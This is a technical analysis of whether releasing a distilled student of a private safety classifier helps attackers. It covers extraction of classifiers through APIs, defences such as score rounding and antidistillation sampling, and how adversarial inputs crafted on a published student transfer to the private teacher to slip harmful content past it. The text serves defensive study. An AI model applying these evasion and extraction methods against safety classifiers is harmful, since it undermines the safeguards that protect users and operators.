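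If the company chose ten million messages without consulting the teacher, we can easily estimate the limit on how much information the teacher's labels carry about it. Bare verdicts carry at most one bit each, or 1.25 megabytes in total. If the teacher flags only 1% of messages, most verdicts are predictable and the limit drops to about 0.1 megabytes. With scores stored at 16 bits instead of verdicts, the limit rises to 20 megabytes. A teacher with 3 billion 16-bit weights takes up 6 gigabytes, so its labels can't contain all its weights.

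Common training practices break the condition. A company might start the student from the teacher's weights, train it to match the teacher's hidden states, or select messages because the teacher was unsure about them. It might also train several students and release the one that agrees best with the teacher. Each practice is another way for information about the teacher to reach the student, and the ceiling has to include that information.

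The bound offers limited reassurance even where it holds. It counts bits regardless of their value, and a few could be enough to show that the teacher misses an entire subject. It also doesn't limit how closely a rebuilt classifier can match the teacher, because a pattern in the labels can extend to messages the teacher never scored.

Even with this bound, a student may reveal more than a guarded API. Suppose an attacker gets 1,000 verdicts from a product before the company closes the account. Those verdicts contain at most 1,000 bits, while the student draws on millions of the teacher's direct scores, on exactly the traffic the company most wants to classify. The student can't supply the teacher's actual verdict on a new input, so the attacker would still need live queries to check whether the student's errors carry over to the teacher.

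API access alone can still reveal a good deal about a classifier. *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-Engineering Attack* (Yao, Xia and colleagues, 2025) reports copying the guardrails of three commercial chatbots with a rule-matching rate above 0.92, for less than $85 in API fees. That rate comes from a multiple-choice test of ethical values, on which a well-behaved language model might do well without copying anything. The rate doesn't show how often a copy and the original would give the same verdict on a message, or whether they miss the same harmful ones.

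### Defences on the query route

Returning verdicts without scores slows extraction but doesn't prevent it, as the logistic example showed. Rounding the scores is a weaker defence. If the three scores in the example were rounded to two decimals, the attacker would calculate weights of about 2.99 and 1.00 instead of 3 and 1. Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding to four or five decimals had no effect on their attack. Rounding to two or three decimals weakened it, but it remained far more effective than using verdicts alone.

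Limits on queries per account fail against attackers with many accounts. *ADS-C* (Ullah and Khojasteh, 2026) cites a campaign disclosed by Anthropic in which about 24,000 fraudulent accounts had over 16 million exchanges with Claude, an average of fewer than 700 per account. The campaign aimed to copy Claude, not its safety classifiers, but the same tactic would get around a query limit on either. Monitoring for suspicious queries also works poorly when the attacker's queries resemble those of ordinary customers.

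Antidistillation sampling takes a different approach, altering the scores so that they mislead anyone who trains on them. The company keeps a small "proxy" student of its own. For each query and each class y, it estimates a number Δ(y), which is positive if learning to favour that class would make the proxy worse. It then changes the probabilities it returns:

log p̂(y) = log p(y) + λΔ(y) + constant

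Here p is the teacher's real probability, p̂ the one the customer sees, and λ the strength of the defence. The constant makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Other researchers designed the method for text generators. In July 2026, Ullah and Khojasteh adapted it to classifiers and found that it reduced the API's accuracy more than the stolen copy's. At one setting on CIFAR-100, a set of pictures in 100 classes, the API lost 12.2 percentage points and the copy lost 5.9. The API lost accuracy because a small change flipped its answer on inputs where the teacher's top two classes were nearly tied. Their own version, ADS-C, calculates for each input the largest λ that leaves the top class unchanged, so the API loses no accuracy.

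| Image set | Classes | Copy's accuracy loss under ADS-C (points) | API's loss under ADS-C (points) | API's loss for equal damage with the unmodified method (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 29.6 | 0 | 32.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 17.4 | 0 | 27.5 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 200 | 13.3 | 0 | 22.2 |

Fidelity fell as well. On CIFAR-10, agreement between copy and teacher dropped from 83% to 52%.

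An attacker can sidestep ADS-C by ignoring the probabilities and training on the top class alone. On CIFAR-100, a copy trained this way reached 47.0% accuracy, compared with 47.3% for one trained on undefended scores. ADS-C guarantees that the top class stays the same but distorts its score, which is a problem for safety classifiers whose operators act on scores above 0.9. The method also hinders copying mainly by scrambling the probabilities of unlikely classes. A yes/no classifier has only one class besides the top one, so the results in the table may not apply to it.

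All of these defences work on answers that leave the company's servers, so they don't protect a downloaded student. The company could scramble the teacher's scores before training the student on them, but that would make the published classifier worse.

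## Do inputs that fool the published copy also fool the private one?

An attacker who has downloaded the student can alter a harmful input until the student rates it harmless, then send the altered input to the company's product. The transfer rate is the share of these adversarial examples that also fool the private teacher. This rate is often well above zero even between classifiers built by different people from different data. A company deciding whether to release its student therefore needs to know how much higher the rate would be for that student than for an independent model.

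### Transfer between two linear classifiers

The logistic classifiers from the extraction example show the mechanism most clearly. Here, each classifier's score is the weighted total plus the offset, without the final squeezing step, and the classifier flags any input that scores above 0. The gradient of a score is a vector that points in the direction in which the score rises fastest. For a linear classifier, the gradient is the vector of weights, which is the same at every input.

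The attacker starts with an input that both classifiers flag and moves it a distance e directly against the student's gradient. Write w for the teacher's weight vector, |w| for its length and θ for the angle between it and the student's weight vector. The teacher's score falls by

e × |w| × cos θ

The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Let m be the teacher's margin, meaning the amount by which the original score exceeded the threshold. The verdict flips when the fall reaches m, at a distance of

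e = m / (|w| cos θ)

For a weight vector of length 2 and a margin of 1, this gives:

| Cosine | Distance at which the teacher flips | Compared with attacking the teacher directly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | the same |
| 0.9 | 0.56 | 1.1 times as far |
| 0.3 | 1.67 | 3.3 times as far |

Only the part of the move that runs along the teacher's gradient changes the teacher's score. Suppose the teacher's weights are 2 and 0, so its score depends only on the first feature, while the student's weights are 0.9 and 0.44. A move of 0.50 against the student's gradient lowers the first feature by 0.45 and the second by 0.22. The teacher's score falls by 0.90, just short of the margin, because the change to the second feature has no effect on it.

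The length of the student's weight vector doesn't appear in the formula, so a student whose scores are much higher or lower than the teacher's is just as useful to an attacker if it weights the features in the same proportions. The company's threshold does affect the distances. If the company flagged everything above −1 instead of 0, an input with a score of 1 would have a margin of 2, and every distance in the table would double. The attacker can't work out this threshold from the student's weights, and an input that only just gets past the student may not get past the teacher.

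### What changes in deep networks

A deep network's gradient changes as the attacker alters the input, but for small changes the linear account still holds approximately, with each model's gradient at the starting input in place of its weights. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) derives this version, measuring an attack by the target's loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. A transfer attack of size e raises the loss by approximately e times the length of the target's gradient times the cosine of the angle between the two models' gradients. An attacker who had the target's weights could use its gradient directly, making the cosine 1, so the cosine is the fraction of a direct attack's effect that a transfer attack achieves.

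Curvature measures how fast the gradient changes. If the curvature of the teacher's score is at most c along the path, the linear estimate for a move of length e can be wrong by up to ½ce². With c = 1 and the teacher from the table, the error for a move of 0.50 is at most 0.125, against a predicted fall of 1. For a move of 1.67, the error could be up to 1.4, which is more than the predicted fall. The linear formula is least reliable when the gradients are poorly aligned, because the attacker then has to move a long way.

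Curvature in the student causes a different problem for the attacker. A bumpy loss surface has many small dips that exist only because of accidents in the student's training, and an attack can get stuck in one that the teacher doesn't share. Demontis and colleagues retrained surrogates on fresh samples of the same kind of data and measured how much their loss changed. On average, the surrogates whose loss varied most produced the least transferable examples.

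Formal results cover networks much simpler than a modern safety classifier. *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions* (Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos, 2019), for example, proves a result for linear classifiers and two-layer networks. The evidence for deeper networks comes mainly from experiments.

### What predicts transfer in experiments

Demontis and colleagues trained surrogates and targets on separate sets of 5,900 images of handwritten 8s and 9s, and never queried the targets. Transfer attacks came closer to the effect of direct ones when the surrogate's and target's gradients were better aligned. Surrogates discouraged from fitting complicated patterns produced examples that transferred better, and training surrogates on only a fifth of the data made little difference.

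In *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023) trained image classifiers in many different ways, used each as a surrogate against several other networks, and correlated the transfer rate with properties of the surrogate. Gradient similarity is the cosine between the surrogate's and target's gradients, averaged over inputs, and a smooth model is one with low average curvature. The ranges cover eight target networks and three limits on how much an input could be changed.

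| Property of the surrogate | Correlation with transfer rate |
|---|---|
| Gradient similarity to the target | 0.59 to 0.92 |
| Smoothness | 0.41 to 0.77 |
| How often its adversarial examples fool the surrogate itself | −0.16 to 0.20 |
| Accuracy | −0.26 to 0.29 |

Similarity and smoothness together accounted for 69% to 92% of the variation in transfer rates. On CIFAR-10, smoothness mattered more and similarity less as the limit on changes grew. This fits the calculation above, since curvature has more effect on longer moves. The correlation with accuracy was weak partly because the researchers used only surrogates that were already fairly accurate. Even so, it suggests that a student's accuracy on ordinary inputs is a poor measure of its usefulness to attackers.

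Smoothness in a surrogate can conflict with having gradients similar to the target's. Zhang and colleagues trained some surrogates on adversarial examples, which made them smoother but made their gradients less similar to the target's. A little of this training raised the transfer rate, but a lot lowered it.

The similarities themselves are surprisingly low. Two ordinary networks of different designs, both trained on CIFAR-10, had an average cosine of only 0.14. That is still far from chance. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, and two random directions in a space that size typically have a cosine of about 0.02. But in the linear formula, a cosine of 0.14 means that a transfer attack has to move about seven times as far as a direct one. Transfer between the same two designs was nevertheless common:

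| Largest change to any pixel value (out of 255) | CIFAR-10, any wrong answer | CIFAR-10, a chosen wrong answer | ImageNette, any wrong answer | ImageNette, a chosen wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 42% | 13% | 11% | 2% |
| 8 | 71% | 33% | 29% | 10% |
| 16 | 91% | 54% | 62% | 34% |

(ImageNette is a set of larger photographs, for which the surrogate was a bigger network of the same family. The target in every column is a network called VGG16.)

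The formula suggests why a low cosine is enough for an attack to transfer. Image networks often have very large gradients, so a direct attack succeeds with a tiny change, and even seven times that change may stay within the limit. The transfer rate then depends as much on how fragile the teacher is as on how closely the student resembles it. The rates also fell sharply when the attack had to produce one particular wrong answer out of many. A classifier with only two verdicts has just one wrong answer, so neither set of columns describes it exactly.

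Keeping a classifier's weights and answers secret did little to protect it in *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates* (Miller and Vosoughi, 2020). Miller and Vosoughi trained surrogates on CIFAR-10 and used them to attack separately trained networks without any access to those networks. One surrogate reduced the accuracy of five targets to between 16% and 27%. An earlier, less fully trained version of the same surrogate reduced it to between 2% and 6%. The paper attributes the stronger effect partly to lower curvature.

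For ordinary photographs, an independent model is already a strong surrogate, so a student can add little. But both models in these experiments were trained on the same kind of data. Demontis and colleagues note that the attacker needs at least a small amount of data resembling the target's. Anyone can collect public examples of insults or spam, but abuse images and detailed weapons questions are much harder to obtain. Independent surrogates for classifiers of such material are therefore likely to be weaker. A student retains some of what its teacher learned from data that outsiders can't get, so it would probably help an attacker most in these areas.

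### Why text is different

An attacker can change a pixel's brightness by a tiny amount, but even the smallest edit to a text adds, removes or replaces a whole character. That change may be too large for the gradient at the original text to predict its effect. The edited text must also keep its harmful meaning, and the product behind the classifier must still be able to interpret it. The evidence from images therefore applies much more directly to published image classifiers than to published text classifiers.

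Demontis and colleagues also tested detectors of malicious Android apps, a case closer to text. The detectors described each app by 5,000 features, such as a permission or a suspicious web address, each present or absent. The simulated attacker could add up to 30 features but remove none, so that the malware kept working. The researchers set each detector to flag 0.5% of legitimate apps and counted how much malware got through, much as an operator would test a safety classifier. The main findings from the digits held here too, with attacks transferring better between models with aligned gradients and from simpler surrogates.

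When an attacker can change only a few features, for example by adding the three that lower the student's score most, the models' agreement on those features matters more than the overall cosine.

| Feature added | Change in student's score | Change in teacher's score |
|---|---|---|
| A | −0.9 | −0.6 |
| B | −0.7 | −0.1 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Total | −2.1 | −1.2 |

A teacher with a margin of 1 changes its label after all three additions but not after the first two. The student and teacher could differ on thousands of other features without affecting this result, but the attack would fail if they differed on these three, even if they matched on nearly all the others.

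Transfer should still be harder with text than in this malware test. An extra phrase can change what a message means, whereas an unused permission doesn't change what an app does. A word's effect also depends on the words around it, so the effects of several changes don't simply add up. If the classifier reads its policy as part of the input, an attacker running the published model also has to guess the company's private wording of that policy.

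Image experiments usually limit changes to what a person would hardly notice, but someone trying to get past a safety classifier only needs the altered content to remain useful, so they can change it more than most experiments allow.

### What distillation adds

Distillation should bring the student's gradient closer to the teacher's. Ojha, Li and colleagues (2022) show in *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* that for linear classifiers, distillation can align the two gradients completely. A student that exactly matches the teacher's scores on d + 1 suitable inputs, where d is the number of features, must have the same weights and offset. An independently trained classifier only has to put each training input on the correct side of its boundary, which many different sets of weights can do.

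In deep networks the effect was much smaller. Ojha and colleagues trained a teacher, distilled students and an independent model with the same design as the students on ImageNet. They altered 5,000 test images to fool the teacher, kept the roughly 85% that succeeded, and tested the other models on them. With two networks from the same family, ResNet50 and ResNet18, the images fooled the independent model 44.2% of the time and the distilled students 48% to 52% of the time, depending on the distillation method. With more than 4,000 images, random variation between images can't easily explain the gap. But the figures average only two training runs, so it is less clear how much the gap would vary with retraining.

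A control experiment showed that the students' extra vulnerability was specific to their own teacher's adversarial examples, and that distillation had not made them fragile in general. The researchers altered images to fool an unrelated network and tried them on students of another teacher. These images fooled distilled and independent models at similar rates, whereas general fragility would have made the distilled models easier to fool.

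The gain also depended on architecture. It appeared in all three pairings of convolutional networks, which process an image by combining information from small patches. When the teacher was a transformer (the design behind most language models) and the student was a convolutional network, distilled and independent students did about equally well. Many open text classifiers and the private models behind them are likely to be transformers, so companies can't count on a difference between distilled and independent students.

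Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum (2019), in *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples*, found a much larger effect because they searched for inputs that would show it. They wanted to help a company prove that someone had copied its model, so they needed inputs on which the original model and any copy would give the same wrong answer but independent models would not. They trained 18 student models on the original model's labels for CIFAR-10 and 18 independent models on the true labels. They then searched for changes to an image that fooled the original and its students but not the independent models, and tested the results on new models of both kinds.

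| Experiment | Students fooled | Independent models fooled | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lukas and colleagues, tightest limit on changes | 85% | 42% | 43 |
| Lukas and colleagues, loosest limit | 98% | 75% | 23 |
| Ojha and colleagues, ResNet50 to ResNet18 | 48–52% | 44% | 4–8 |

In the first two rows, a model counts as fooled only if it gives the same wrong answer as the teacher. With ten classes, 42% is far above chance. Lukas and colleagues point out that many of the examples made the teacher mistake one class for a similar one, such as a cat for a dog, and an independent model that misclassifies a cat is also likely to label it a dog.

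The two studies are compatible because they tested different kinds of examples. Ojha and colleagues used ordinary adversarial examples, so their 4 to 8 points better indicate how much distillation adds to an ordinary attack. Lukas and colleagues selected the examples that best separated students from other models, and showed that a student can inherit specific weaknesses that independent models mostly lack. Students inherited these weaknesses even when their convolutional designs differed from the teacher's. But a student trained to resist adversarial examples repeated only about 15% of the mistakes that the examples were designed to cause in the teacher.

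In Lukas and colleagues' results, the gap between students and independent models narrowed as the limit on changes loosened, because larger changes fooled the independent models too. If an attacker can make large changes, an independent surrogate may work nearly as well as a student. Distillation matters most when the attacker can make only small changes, for instance because a larger edit would destroy the harmful content.

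Students can inherit strengths as well as weaknesses. In another experiment, Ojha and colleagues trained a teacher to ignore changes in an image's colours. Its answer stayed the same after such a change 92.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for a student trained independently. A student distilled from the teacher's scores reached 82.1% without training on any altered images. The gain was considerably smaller when the teacher hadn't trained on altered colours. A published student might therefore show which kinds of disguise a company has trained its private classifier to see through, and by elimination which ones it hasn't.

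Ordinary data can hide these similarities. Ojha and colleagues trained a teacher on three versions of a handwritten-digit task (plain, coloured and set against photographs) and distilled it into a student using only the plain digits. They measured how much the student's and teacher's decision regions overlapped. On plain digits, the overlap was 0.91 for an independent student and 0.93 for one distilled from the teacher's scores. On coloured digits, which neither student had trained on, it was 0.42 for the independent student and 0.67 for the distilled one. A company that compared its models only on typical traffic might conclude that distillation had barely increased their similarity, and miss a much larger effect on unusual inputs, which include adversarial examples.

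### From the student back to the teacher

In both studies of distilled pairs, the researchers used the teacher's weights to craft inputs and then tested those inputs on students. An attacker working from a release does the reverse, using the student to try to fool the teacher.

The cosine between two models' gradients is the same in both directions, but their margins and gradient lengths differ. Suppose moving an input directly by 0.50 flips the teacher's decision, while 0.25 is enough for the less robust student. With a cosine of 0.9, examples made on the teacher need a move of 0.28 to fool the student, while examples made on the student need 0.56 to fool the teacher. Experiments that measure transfer from teacher to student would then overstate the risk of a release.

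An attack on the student may also exploit one of the student's own mistakes rather than a weakness inherited from the teacher. Comparing the student with independent models would help the attacker only a little in telling which, because an error those models don't share could come from the teacher or from the student's own training.

A student whose size or training makes it smoother than the teacher could help the attacker, because adversarial examples made on the student may transfer to the teacher better than the teacher's would transfer to the student. Without measurements, it isn't clear which of these effects is larger.

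In *Teach Me to Trick*, Pradhan, Shiwakoti and Bathuri (2025) distilled a small student network from two larger teachers on CIFAR-10, then used adversarial examples made on the student to attack a third, separately trained network. The student's examples fooled the third network 95% of the time, compared with 96% for examples made on both teachers together and 93% and 91% for each teacher alone. A small student can therefore be as good a surrogate as the large models it came from. But the experiment included no student trained without teachers, so it doesn't show how much distillation helped, and it didn't test the examples on the teachers themselves. Students trained at a higher temperature gave less transferable examples, which suggests that the details of distillation matter.

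Lukyanov, Perminov and colleagues (2024), in *Model Mimic Attack*, run from student to teacher and offer a mathematical guarantee that some adversarial example will eventually transfer. Their attacker trains a student on the teacher's answers, attacks the student and tries the result on the teacher. If it fails, the attacker adds the teacher's answer to the training data and starts another round. The guarantee rests on several assumptions:

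- The teacher returns its probability for every class, and the attacker can keep querying it.
- After each round, the student gives the same verdict as the teacher on every input queried so far, with nearly the same probabilities.
- The difference between the two models' outputs has a bounded gradient near the original input, so it can't jump suddenly.
- The attack on the student succeeds in every round.

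Because all the attempts lie within a fixed distance of the original input, an endless series of them must include some that lie very close together. The student already matches the teacher at the earlier of two such attempts, and the bounded gradient keeps their outputs close at the later one. Eventually, an input that fools the student must therefore fool the teacher too. The proof doesn't establish how many rounds this takes.

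Publishing a student doesn't meet these conditions. The student is fixed, and the company's product usually reveals only whether some part of the system refused. Lukyanov and colleagues say their theorem would need significant changes to cover a teacher that returns only verdicts. An attacker could keep training the published student on whatever answers the product gives, but the theorem's guarantee wouldn't apply.

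The attack needed few queries in practice. Against a ResNet50 teacher on CIFAR-10, successful attacks took an average of 33 queries with a very small student and 530 with a larger one. The students began with no knowledge of the teacher, so the experiment doesn't show how many queries a published student would save. It does suggest that a student far simpler than its teacher can still be useful for an attack on inputs near a chosen starting point.

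The number of failed attempts matters because a company can close an attacker's account. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the transfer rate, an attacker fails (1 − p) / p times on average before the first success.

| Transfer rate | Average failures before first success |
|---|---|
| 2% | 49 |
| 10% | 9 |
| 44% | 1.3 |
| 52% | 0.9 |

An 8-point increase in the success rate reduces the average number of failed attempts before the first success by 40 if the rate starts at 2%, but by less than half an attempt if it starts at 44%. In Ojha and colleagues' test with ResNet50 and ResNet18, distillation added at most about 8 points to a baseline of 44%, which would make little practical difference. The same gain could matter a great deal for a classifier that inputs made using independent surrogates rarely fool. Attempts on similar inputs tend to succeed or fail together,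 so the number of failures varies widely around the average.

### Language models and safety classifiers

Evidence from chat models is mixed. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) describe the transfer of jailbreaks between models as inconsistent and sometimes elusive, especially against heavily safety-trained models. They found transfer more likely between models with similar internal representations. Jailbreaks that worked on a student model were also more likely to work on its teacher after the student had trained on the teacher's answers to harmless prompts.

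If safety classifiers behave in the same way, a company couldn't prevent attacks from transferring just by leaving harmful examples out of its distillation data. The student might still learn to represent text as the teacher does, and so share some of its weaknesses on harmful text. But transfer rates for chat models can't be used as estimates for classifiers, because an attack on a chat model succeeds only if the model produces a useful harmful answer, while an attack on a classifier only has to get a score below the threshold.

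No public study appears to have made adversarial examples on a published safety classifier and tested them on that classifier's private teacher. Outsiders would struggle to run this test because OpenAI and Mistral haven't named a private teacher for their open classifiers, and an attempt through a live product would test all its safeguards together. The company that trained both models could run the comparison internally, with an independent model as the baseline.

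## How does the training loss change what the copy reveals?

A training loss measures how far a model's answers are from the ones its developer wants, and training adjusts the model's weights to reduce it. In distillation, the loss determines whether the student is trained to reproduce the teacher's verdicts alone, its confidence in them, or the internal numbers from which it computes them.

### Distilling a small safety classifier

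In *HarmAug*, Lee, Seong and colleagues (2024) distilled Llama Guard 3, an open classifier with 8 billion parameters, into a student with 435 million, small enough for a phone. They started from a public dataset of prompts and responses labelled for harm. The dataset covered too few kinds of harmful request, so they had a language model write 100,000 more harmful requests and other models write a refusal and a harmful answer to each. Llama Guard 3 then labelled the 200,000 new pairs. The loss weighted Llama Guard 3's verdicts and the dataset's labels equally, but for the new pairs both came from Llama Guard 3.

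| Model | Parameters | Average F1 | Average AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (the teacher) | 8 billion | 70.5% | 76.7% |
| Aegis-Guard | 7 billion | 70.4% | 78.9% |
| WildGuard | 7 billion | 74.8% | not available |
| Student without the new pairs | 435 million | 72.7% | 79.6% |
| Student with the new pairs | 435 million | 73.6% | 83.6% |

(The averages cover four public benchmarks. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarises precision and recall over all thresholds instead of one.)

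The student scored higher than its teacher, so it can't be a faithful copy. The gap was widest on ToxicChat, where the student's F1 was 62.8% and the teacher's was 48.6%. Training on the dataset's own labels probably kept the student from learning some of the teacher's mistakes, and an attacker can't find those mistakes by studying the student.

The two models were similar in other respects. Lee and colleagues trained a language model to write prompts that drew answers the student rated as harmful, as developers do when they test a chatbot before release. The average score was 0.83 from the student and 0.82 from the teacher. Prompts tuned in the same way to two older hate-speech classifiers scored 0.84 on those classifiers and 0.00 on Llama Guard 3. So inputs tuned to score high on the student also scored high on the teacher. But an attacker wants low scores, and this experiment didn't test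 whether those carry over. The older classifiers are also a weak baseline, with an average F1 of 30% or less on the benchmarks. A model of the student's size trained only on the dataset's labels would have been a fairer comparison.

The student and teacher also both did badly on one collection of disguised requests. An independent model might have failed too, so this doesn't prove that the student inherited the weakness. After brief further training on such requests, the student caught most of them, while the teacher still did badly. Later updates can therefore change which mistakes the two models share.

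### Four losses

Let z be the teacher's logit for a message and v the student's. A logit here is the model's "yes" number minus its "no" number. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x) turns a logit into a probability.

With hard labels, y is 1 if the teacher flags the message and 0 if it doesn't. The usual loss is cross-entropy:

loss = −y ln σ(v) − (1 − y) ln(1 − σ(v))

With hard labels, the student learns only which side of the threshold each message falls on, not how far from it. Lee and colleagues used hard labels throughout, so their 200,000 new pairs gave the student at most 200,000 bits about the teacher, or 25 kilobytes.

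With soft labels, the student tries to match the teacher's probabilities. The developer first divides both models' logits by a temperature τ, which gives p = σ(z/τ) for the teacher and q = σ(v/τ) for the student:

loss = τ² [p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))]

The part in brackets is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero only when the two probabilities are equal. The factor τ² makes up for the divergence's weaker effect on training at high temperatures. Soft labels give the student the teacher's level of confidence.

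Logit matching skips the probabilities:

loss = ½(z − v)²

When the loss compares logits directly, an error of 3 in the logit adds the same amount to the loss whether the teacher's probability is near 0.5 or close to 0 or 1, so the student learns the teacher's margin even on messages far from the decision boundary.

The last option is to match hidden states, also called hidden features. Let f be the teacher's list of numbers at some layer and g the student's. A small extra function r, which the developer trains at the same time, converts g to the length of f:

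loss = ½ |f − r(g)|²

A layer with 1,000 units produces 1,000 numbers per message, while a logit is a single number. Those 1,000 numbers can encode distinctions that never affect the teacher's verdict.

Training the student to match more of the teacher's numbers doesn't necessarily make it behave more like the teacher. In the colour experiment by Ojha and colleagues, matching a middle layer passed on little of the teacher's insensitivity to altered colours. Matching layers closer to the output passed on more, and the effect was largest around the logits. A student that matches only a middle layer can still use that layer's features differently in its later layers.

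The adversarial test showed little difference between training losses. Transfer rates from the teacher to students trained to match its probabilities, middle-layer features or late-layer features were within 4 points of one another, too close to rank the three methods.

### A worked example of temperature

Suppose the teacher flags two messages, one with a logit of 3 and the other with a logit of 6.

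| Teacher's logit | Probability at temperature 1 | Probability at temperature 4 | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.679 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.818 | 1 |

Soft labels preserve the difference between the messages, which hard labels discard. They preserve it at either temperature, because anyone who knows the temperature can recover the logit as τ ln(p / (1 − p)). A higher temperature therefore adds no information in principle, but it makes the margin easier to learn because it widens the gap between the two probabilities from 0.045 to 0.138.

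Suppose the student gives both messages a logit of 3, which is right for the first and too low for the second. The slope of the loss, which determines how strongly training raises the student's logit, is τ(p − q). For the second message, this is 0.045 at temperature 1 and 0.55 at temperature 4, about 12 times as much. As the temperature rises further, the slope approaches (z − v)/4, or 0.75 here. This is a quarter of the slope for logit matching, so training on soft labels at a very high temperature amounts to logit matching.

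A hard label would push both messages' scores up with a slope of 0.047. For the second message, soft labels at temperature 1 have almost the same effect as a hard label. If a company's teacher is nearly always certain, soft labels at that temperature therefore reveal little about the teacher's margins.

### Temperature in experiments

The available experiments suggest that a higher temperature makes the student a worse guide to the teacher, contrary to the reasoning above. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, found that raising the temperature made students significantly less similar to their teachers. Pradhan and colleagues compared temperatures of 1 and 5 in eight pairs of students and used each student to attack a third network. The higher temperature lowered the success rate of their strongest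 attack in all eight pairs, by 1 to 10 percentage points.

The loss formula that Mason-Williams and colleagues give has no τ² factor, which may explain part of this. In the example above, leaving the factor out cuts the slope at temperature 4 from 0.55 to 0.035, below the slope at temperature 1. The true labels in the same loss keep their full effect, so the teacher has less influence on the result. The missing factor can't be the whole explanation, because Pradhan and colleagues saw the drop even in students trained on soft labels alone. They suggest that very flat probabilities obscure the decision boundary.

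Both sets of experiments used models that choose among many options. A student trained at a high temperature also has to match the teacher's scores for options that neither model would ever pick. A yes/no classifier has no such options, so the results may not apply to it. The only comparison for safety classifiers is in *HarmAug*, where hard labels gave a better AUPRC than any of the higher temperatures. Lee and colleagues measured how useful the student was, not how closely it resembled the teacher.

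### Copying the teacher's mistakes

Mason-Williams and colleagues also measured agreement separately on inputs the teacher gets right and inputs it gets wrong. They trained more than 4,000 models on images, sound and text. The loss combined true labels with the teacher's soft labels at temperature 1, with the teacher's share ranging from 10% to 90%. For comparison, they trained independent models from the same starting weights as the students.

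| Teacher | Independent model disagrees with teacher | Student disagrees with teacher (90% share) |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifier, ordinary training | 15.3% | 15.1% |
| Image classifier, trained on altered images | 19.6% | 13.6% |
| Small language model | 24.6% | 18.2% |
| Small language model, student half as wide | 25.2% | 21.4% |

Where distillation increased agreement, it did so mainly on the teacher's mistakes. For the language model in the third row, agreement rose by up to 10 percentage points on inputs the teacher got wrong and by just over 2 on inputs it got right. Part of this difference arises because independent models already agree with the teacher on most inputs it gets right, which leaves less room for an increase. The added agreement still helps an attacker because it is concentrated on the inputs the teacher gets wrong.

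Raising the teacher's share of the loss strengthened the effect, and so did using a larger student. As the student's width increased from 10% of the teacher's to 100%, the gain in agreement on correct answers grew about 2.4 times and the gain in agreement on mistakes grew more than 5 times. The same company might therefore reveal less by publishing a much smaller student, though that student would be somewhat less accurate.

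In the first row of the table, distillation passed on almost nothing from the teacher. That teacher classified 99.98% of its training images correctly, with almost complete confidence, so its soft labels for those images were nearly identical to the true labels. The students trained on the same images. The second teacher classified only 84% of its training images correctly, so its soft labels carried more information about the teacher itself. A company's classifier would similarly produce more revealing labels when scoring fresh traffic, because it is less certain there than on examples it has memorised.

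### Label smoothing

Label smoothing also softens the labels, but without a teacher. For K classes and a smoothing factor α, the developer replaces each true label y, which is 0 or 1, with

y(1 − α) + α/K

With two classes and α = 0.1, the smoothed targets are 0.95 and 0.05. The two messages in the temperature example would get the same target, and a model that matched the targets exactly would give every harmful message a logit of 2.94. Smoothing therefore limits the model's confidence but adds no information about which messages are borderline.

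As a control, Mason-Williams and colleagues kept the distillation loss but replaced the teacher's probabilities with equal ones for every class, which is equivalent to label smoothing. On images and sound, the control was often more accurate than the distilled student. When the teacher was trained on altered images, the control reached 65.7% accuracy, compared with 64.4% for the best distilled student, and disagreed with the teacher on 24.0% of images. Distillation did better by half a point on text and by about two points on ImageNet with a smaller student. A company that has good human labels should therefore check whether smoothing them works as well as distillation. If it does, the company can publish a model trained without the teacher.

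Zhang and colleagues measured what smoothing does to a model's value as a surrogate. Smoothing the labels lowered the curvature of image classifiers, but the accompanying loss of gradient similarity outweighed the benefit to an attacker. These are the transfer rates from a small network to a larger one of the same family on CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8 out of 255 per pixel value:

| Training of the surrogate | Transfer rate |
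|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.9% |
| Label smoothing, α about 0.1 | 47.5% |
| Blending pairs of images and their labels, mildest setting | 57.1% |
| Adversarial training | 87.8% |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 97.5% |

Sharpness-aware minimisation looks for weights that can change slightly without raising the loss much. Developers use it because it tends to improve accuracy on new data. In these experiments, it made surrogates smoother and brought their gradients closer to those of other models. A company trying only to make its published classifier more accurate could therefore make it more useful to attackers.

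Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop in similarity to the change in training data. A surrogate trained on altered labels has different gradients from a target trained on the original ones. None of their surrogates was trained with a teacher. Smoothing might reduce the similarity between student and teacher less when the teacher's soft labels still make up most of the student's loss.

Label smoothing can make a classifier seem harder to fool than it is. In *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained an image classifier with a smoothing factor of 0.9, which with ten classes sets the target for the correct class at just 0.19. The classifier kept 75% accuracy under a standard attack, while an unsmoothed one fell to 0%. Attacks that tried more starting points cut the smoothed classifier's accuracy to as little as 0.15%, and examples made on an ordinary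 network, with no access to the smoothed one, cut it to 8.15%. Smoothing had made the gradients misleading without removing the adversarial examples. A company that tests a smoothed student with one standard attack could therefore wrongly conclude that the student is hard to fool and of little use as a surrogate.

### Stopping training early

Developers usually keep the version of a model with the lowest loss on held-out data. Miller and Vosoughi found strong surrogates much earlier in training, often between the 20th and 40th pass through the data, while the lowest-loss version came after 80 or more. For almost every attack, the same early version worked best against all the targets, so an attacker could choose it by testing on their own models, without querying the real target. On ImageNet the gains were smaller, and one of the five surrogate designs didn't benefit consistently.

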